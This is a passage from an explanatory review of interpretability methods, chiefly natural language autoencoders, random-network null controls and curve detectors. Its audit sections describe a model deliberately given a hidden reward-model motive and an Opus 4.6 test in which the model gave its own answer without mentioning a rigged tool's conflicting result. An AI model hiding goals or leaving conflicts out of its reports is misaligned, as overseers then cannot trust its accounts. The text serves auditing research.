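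They then trained the target model on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and games. The target learned these facts, but neither method recovered any of them from its activations. In another version, they used realistic names but shuffled people's attributes so that the attributes no longer matched what the names commonly suggest. The verbalizers' answers matched the original associations better than they matched the shuffled facts the target had learned.

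The team also reversed the experiment by training the verbalizer, instead of the target, on the invented facts. The question-answering model scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Some answers would be right by chance, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the invented values themselves must have come from the verbalizer, since the target was never trained on them.

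Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, but an NLA's verbalizer is also a full language model. In Anthropic's search for a hidden motive, the verbalizer started as a copy of the model being investigated, so it had also learned about the invented Oxford study. It can therefore help reveal what the model knows. But when its text mentions reward models at a particular token, the idea may come from its own knowledge rather than from that token's activation. A null control would be to run the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and see whether it still mentions reward models.

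Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a test that avoids much of this problem. They studied models trained to conceal a secret word and subtracted the original model's activations from those of each trained model. They then used an NLA built for the original model, which had not been taught the secret, to describe the difference. Its descriptions revealed the word for most of the trained models. Training the NLA further on such differences improved the results, including on models not used in that training. NLAs can thus recover information that comes from the target model, at least when the information is a single word and researchers have a version of the model without it.

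### Claims about the text and claims about the model

The error rates so far are for claims about the input text, which researchers can check. But NLAs are attractive for their claims about the model's processing, such as what it plans or suspects. Denamganaï distinguishes facts that can be determined from the conversation, facts that can be determined from the activation, and facts about the whole computation, and tested only the first kind.

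An NLA could be better or worse at describing processing than at describing the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* recommends treating the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum for claims that can't be checked. This is a sensible precaution, but there is no proof that errors about processing are at least as common. For example, an activation might represent a model's plan much more clearly than it represents a name the model read 200 words earlier.

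A description can also be wrong about the text but right about the model. At the end of the couplet's first line, a claim that the text mentions a rabbit is false because the word hasn't appeared yet, but the editing experiment suggests that the model was already preparing to write it. A judge that compares claims only with the source text could count this description as a confabulation. Conversely, a description could summarize a conversation accurately but give a false account of why the model answered as it did.

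### NLAs in safety audits

By May 2026, Anthropic had used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and it planned to keep using them. Its researchers look for recurring themes instead of relying on single claims, and they try to confirm their findings with other methods.

In one case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the model replied, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected the cause was training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not. They later found such examples in the training data.

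In another case, the team gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate analysis of how its features influenced the answer supported this. Some descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team concluded that the model had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

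These checks were possible because the behaviors left other evidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that such evidence is missing in the cases where people most want to use NLAs. The researchers who gave Haiku 3.5 a hidden motive knew what it was, but they would have no such knowledge if a model developed one by accident.

NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so auditors can't apply it to every token of a long transcript. They have to choose which tokens to examine and may miss the relevant passage, as happened in the blackmail test.

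### Rewarding more than the average activation

Researchers have proposed changes both to NLAs and to the models they describe. Lek and colleagues point out that, of all the activations that fit a description, only their average affects the loss. If μ is that average and all activations have length 1, the lowest possible expected loss is 2 − 2‖μ‖. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The word "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but right and left average to zero, so the lowest possible expected loss is 2 with or without the word, and the verbalizer isn't rewarded for including it.

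An alternative method, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and trains the reconstructor to remove it using the description. Suppose the activation points right, but noise has moved it halfway toward up. Without a description, the original direction is about equally likely to be right or up. The description "horizontal" lets the reconstructor rule out up and recover the activation more accurately. The verbalizer's reward depends on how much its text helps the reconstructor across many levels of noise.

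| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary NLA | Flow-NLA | Questions answered correctly, ordinary NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Lek and colleagues trained the ordinary NLAs in this table themselves. Flow-NLA descriptions were about as useful as those from the ordinary NLAs and contained fewer errors, but most of their claims were still unsupported or contradicted. The improvement came mainly from preventing the increase in errors during reinforcement learning. The new loss doesn't require true statements either, so a false claim that helps remove the noise still earns a reward.

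### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on, but the claims did not improve in an independent check. The method that worked, RECAP, changes the model under study. While the model trains, simple linear predictors try to read chosen facts from its activations, such as which words appeared recently. Training then minimizes

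total loss = text prediction loss + w × error of the linear predictors

where w sets how much readability counts. The model therefore learns to keep these facts in a form that a linear probe can extract.

With RECAP, new NLAs stated the chosen facts in the artificial stories correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, 44% of the words the verbalizer listed from the text were correct, compared with 6% without RECAP.

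A separate probe was more reliable than the verbalizer. With RECAP, it ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Dingeto then simulated an adversary who inserted false words into descriptions while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible. The probe ranked true claims above these false claims 95% of the time with RECAP and 51% without it, which is close to guessing.

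RECAP covers only facts that someone chose in advance, and it can't make an existing model readable without further training. The facts become harder to read within a few hundred steps if training continues without the predictors. Even when they stay readable, the model may not use them. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behavior hardly changed.

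## What evidence turns an input-space explanation into a claim about mechanism?

An explanation can describe a feature's inputs correctly and still be wrong about what the feature does. A mechanistic claim therefore requires ruling out four possibilities. The method may produce equally good explanations for a network that has learned nothing. The explanation may fit only the inputs it came from. The feature may have no effect on the network's output. Or the network may use the feature for something other than what the explanation states.

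### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using an analysis that was standard at the time, they found voxels in its brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations.

The analysis had tested each voxel separately. With 50,000 voxels and a threshold of 1 in 1,000, about 50 would pass by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests limits the chance of even one false positive in the whole scan to 1 in 1,000.

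*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a version of BERT with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for directions in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. They found such directions in many layers, as long as they didn't correct for the number of tests.

A correction won't help when a probe succeeds because a random network's activations still depend on the words in the input. The paper therefore proposes to treat an explanation as an estimate and to test it against explicit alternatives, such as the same architecture with random weights. Researchers run the whole method on B random networks and calculate

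p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The table shows the results when the researchers compared each of three probing results with 100 random networks.

| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review, from BERT | Better in every layer | No significant difference in any layer |
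| Part of speech, from BERT | Better in every layer | Significantly better only in the middle layers |
| Location of a named place, from Pythia-160M | Better in every layer | Significantly better in the final layers |

In the third test, the networks kept their trained word embeddings, and only the later layers were random. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the random layers. It did somewhat better after the trained layers than after the random ones, so the trained layers add something, but much of the location information was already in the embeddings.

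The comparison measures what the trained layers add to information already available from the words, so it does not show that most of BERT's layers lack information about parts of speech. The sentiment result also does not prove that training adds nothing, because the trained model's advantage grew in later layers, although it did not reach significance.

The random-network controls for SAE labels and heat maps follow the same logic. Researchers can use other controls for other questions, for example randomizing only one block of layers to test whether a finding depends on that block.

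### When several explanations fit

Even if an explanation beats a random-network baseline, that doesn't rule out rival explanations of the trained network. Statisticians call a question identifiable if the data can single out one answer, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that most of the common questions in interpretability aren't identifiable.

In a minimal example, the input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher tests whether a set of units is responsible for the output by setting all the others to 0 and checking whether the output is still correct. It is correct whether the researcher keeps only A, only B, or both. Choosing the smallest explanation doesn't decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

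The researcher can settle the question with a different intervention, setting A to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, but it would stay 0 if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 likewise refutes the claim that only A matters, so both units must be part of the explanation.

In this example we know in advance which intervention will separate the candidate explanations, but finding that intervention in a large network is an unsolved problem. Until someone finds it, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, not just the one the method returned.

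### Inputs chosen to break the explanation

Two labels can also fit the same feature. Suppose a feature fires on every apology and on nothing else, but its label is "guilt". If 98% of passages contain either both guilt and an apology or neither, the label will correctly predict whether the feature fires for 98% of randomly chosen passages. It will be wrong about the other 2%, where someone feels guilty without apologizing or apologizes without feeling guilty.

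A test of the label should therefore include many of these near misses, like the "won't" and "don't" that the SAGE agent tried. They can show that a label is too broad or names the wrong one of two related concepts. But even a label that passes this test only describes when the feature fires.

### What excites a feature and what the feature does

A feature's effect on the output need not resemble the inputs that activate it. In an SAE, the encoder determines when a feature fires, but the feature's effect depends on its decoder direction and on how later layers process that direction.

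Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that fires mostly on sentences about business and competition. When they amplified it, the model produced more words about war. Together, these results suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", which a label based only on the inputs that activate it most would miss.

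The team compared labels based on the inputs that activate a feature most strongly with labels based on the words the feature promotes. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. In the output test, a judge saw three sets of texts written by the model being explained, one with this feature amplified and two with different random features amplified. The judge had to pick the set that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

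Labels based on inputs usually scored higher on the first test and labels based on outputs on the second, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels based on both inputs and outputs generally did best on both tests.

For 100 SAE features whose labels passed both tests, the researchers compared the input and output labels by hand. The labels were similar in 41%. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, in another 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label, and in 13% they had no clear relation. Since the comparison left out labels that failed either test, it doesn't show how often input and output labels differ among all features.

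Labels based on a feature's outputs can also reveal activating inputs that a corpus missed. In one study, researchers took features that had never fired on the texts in a public database and tried up to 1,600 prompts on each, based on the words the feature promotes or suppresses. This activated 62% of the features in one type of sparse autoencoder (SAE) and 9% in another. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start marker and a single word. With so many attempts per feature, we would need a control using random words to tell how much the labels helped.

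Some features have no simple interpretation in terms of inputs. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes one that makes a model write words about reputation. Predicting when such a feature fires might require reproducing much of the computation that leads up to it, but its effect on the output is easy to see.

### Choosing features that change the output

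Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features in two Gemma 2 models on both their inputs and their effects on output. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction would promote most if it went straight to the model's last step. The feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear on this list. Its output score measures how much amplifying the feature in the full model raises the probability of the listed tokens.

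Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while in the last third it was the other way around. A feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When the team amplified the "hair" feature by a suitable amount, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

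Amplifying the "primary" feature had little visible effect until the team turned it up very high. The model then wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". So a low output score doesn't mean a feature has no effect. This one seems to represent the word the model has just read, which later layers use to predict what usually follows it.

Arad and colleagues used the output score to choose features for AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models toward a concept. Higher scores are better.

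| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered features with the original AxBench results. Compared with their own rerun, the filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other. The filtered scores also cover fewer concepts, because removing a feature removes the concept paired with it. The filter still appears to help, and later work is consistent with this. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, for several steering methods and tasks, that selecting features by how well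 their activations correlate with a behavior is not the best way to produce it.

### Causal relevance and causal role

An intervention that changes the output shows that a component is causally relevant, but not what role it plays. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupted the birds' singing at once, but when researchers destroyed the region permanently, the birds had trouble singing at first and then recovered. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits that normally receive input from the region, so the disruption didn't show that the region itself generates the song.

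When researchers remove an attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) from a language model, later components can partly compensate within the same run, by an amount that varies between inputs. Suppose a head adds 10 to the score of the correct answer, and removing it causes a later component to add 6 more. The score falls by only 4, so the head looks less important than it is. In other cases, the effect of removing a component can overstate what it does.

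To test a claim about a component's role, researchers have to say what operation the component performs and predict what should follow, such as where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. Editing an NLA description of a rabbit changed the rhyme that Claude chose, which showed that the activation was relevant to that choice. A claim that the activation holds a plan for the rhyme would also have to predict, for example, which parts of the line the edit should leave unchanged.

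A claim about mechanism also has to explain how components with known roles work together. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a brain area that mice use to plan movements, which is active in both hemispheres while a mouse waits to move. When researchers briefly silenced the area in one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced it in both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Each hemisphere can evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing only one would not have shown.

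A complete list of parts and connections isn't enough to explain a mechanism. He et al. point out that neuroscientists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but that this map alone did not explain how its nervous system produces behavior.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to meet all these requirements. It argues that ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 each detect curves of a particular orientation.

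Optimized images for these neurons always showed curves, even when the team also optimized for variety. Many of the photographs that most excited one neuron showed clocks, so it was unclear whether the neuron detected clocks or curves. To find out, Nick Cammarata took more than 800 images from across the neuron's whole range of activation and sorted them by hand, without seeing how strongly each had excited it. Almost all the images with the highest activations contained curves of the right orientation, and those with lower activations contained flatter or tilted curves.

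Images he labeled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's total activation across the dataset. The team thinks the rest came from noise and from faint curves he missed. As evidence, they made pictures of what had excited the neuron in these images, and many of the pictures showed subtle curves. But the pictures are based on the activity of earlier neurons, many of which detect lines and curves, so they might show curves even where an image has none.

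The labels also suggested that most curves hardly excited the neuron. This result is harder to interpret, because the neuron is silent on 89% of images. If Cammarata had mistakenly labeled 1% of those images as curves, and genuine curves of the right orientation appeared in 1 image in 1,000, the mistakes would outnumber the genuine curves by about nine to one.

The team avoided this problem by drawing its own curves. Some of them activated a neuron 24 standard deviations more strongly than the average image did. The team also tested angles, which resemble curves, because a neuron that responded to any edge with the right orientation should respond to them too. The neuron responded weakly when one side of the angle lined up with its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle looked most like that curve. Rounding the corner increased the response further. When the team rotated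 a photograph of a curve, one neuron's response faded as the next neuron's grew.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, then looked at the weights. The positive weights that connect an earlier, simpler curve detector to one of the ten neurons lie along a curve, so the neuron adds up evidence for small pieces of that curve. Later units that respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces receive input from the ten neurons in the expected way.

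Finally, the team built the detectors by hand, using a small Python program to fill in the weights for hundreds of neurons in five layers (Olah, 2020, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*). In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) found that the hand-built detectors responded to drawn curves in approximately the same way as the original neurons, across a range of sizes and orientations.

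This is strong evidence about how the neurons detect curves, because the team could write down only what it had understood. But the comparison covers only the neurons' responses to drawings. Showing that the hand-built neurons can do the same job for the rest of the network requires putting them in place of the originals and having the network classify photographs.

### Five principles and a starting point

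Hu and colleagues organize the path from an observation to a mechanism into five principles, preceded by one that applies to all of them. Researchers can address them in any order and return to earlier ones as they learn more. The curve detectors do well on most of them:

| Principle | Evidence for the curve detectors |
|---|---|
| 0. Ask how much a finding depends on how it was measured | Optimized images, photographs, drawings and weights gave the same answer |
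| 1. Treat the choice of neuron, feature or circuit as a hypothesis | Partial: the team started from single neurons, which turned out to be incomplete |
| 2. Separate information that is present from information the network uses | Later shape detectors take input from the curve neurons |
| 3. Separate causal relevance from causal role | The weights show how the neurons compute their response |
| 4. Find out how the roles fit together | A hand-built circuit of five layers reproduces the responses |
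| 5. Look for what stays the same in other conditions or networks | The team found curve detectors in every vision model it studied in detail |

The ten curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 left some orientations poorly covered. Cammarata and colleagues attributed this partly to other neurons that respond to two orientations at once. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and found additional curve detectors that fill in gaps. Single neurons were a good place to start, but the full set of curve features also includes directions that combine several neurons.

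The evidence that the network uses the curve detectors is less direct than the evidence for how they work. None of the seven arguments that Olah and colleagues give for the curve detectors involves removing the neurons and measuring the effect on the network's output. Olah's talk does report that removing a different unit, which detects animal heads and necks facing right, caused the network to misclassify animals facing that way.

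Even in this case, some questions remain unanswered. Tiny changes in a drawn curve can change a neuron's response by several standard deviations. The neurons also respond more strongly to curves with short perpendicular lines along them, and nobody is sure why. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the neurons also respond to some rare second stimulus, and that they don't understand many small weights.

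### What the full standard costs

Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the curve detectors in a week but spent months on them, even though they had chosen an easy case. Curves are simple to draw at any size or angle, and the neurons are close enough to the input to trace every connection back to the pixels. A "guilt" feature in a large language model has neither advantage. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes another family of neurons, which respond to a change from fine to coarse detail, but these are also in the early layers of a vision network.

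In 2020, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", mostly by quicker methods. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o has 2.1 million features, and studying each one for a week would take about 40,000 years of work. AI agents can already write near-miss inputs and revise labels much faster than people, but working out an algorithm from the weights is harder to automate.

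Much useful work doesn't need to meet this standard. Researchers exploring a network need ideas to test, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts such work from its requirements. Auditors have deadlines and often don't need a mechanism. When NLA descriptions suggested that translated training examples were making Claude answer in Russian, Anthropic's researchers could confirm it by finding the examples, without knowing how the activation had influenced the answer.

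Cammarata and colleagues write that they understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance. They consider optimized images and dataset examples, which take seconds to look up, to be together strong evidence of what a neuron does. But they needed months of further work to confirm that their first impression was right. First impressions of BERT's neurons were just as clear, but they differed from one collection of texts to another.

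The objection also applies much more to some requirements than to others. Establishing a role and tracing a circuit can take months, but Arad and colleagues' output score takes one run of the model per feature. Many null controls need no retraining, and some need only a single run on altered activations or a partly randomized network. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold, so the time a full investigation takes is no reason to skip the control that would have exposed the dead salmon result as spurious.
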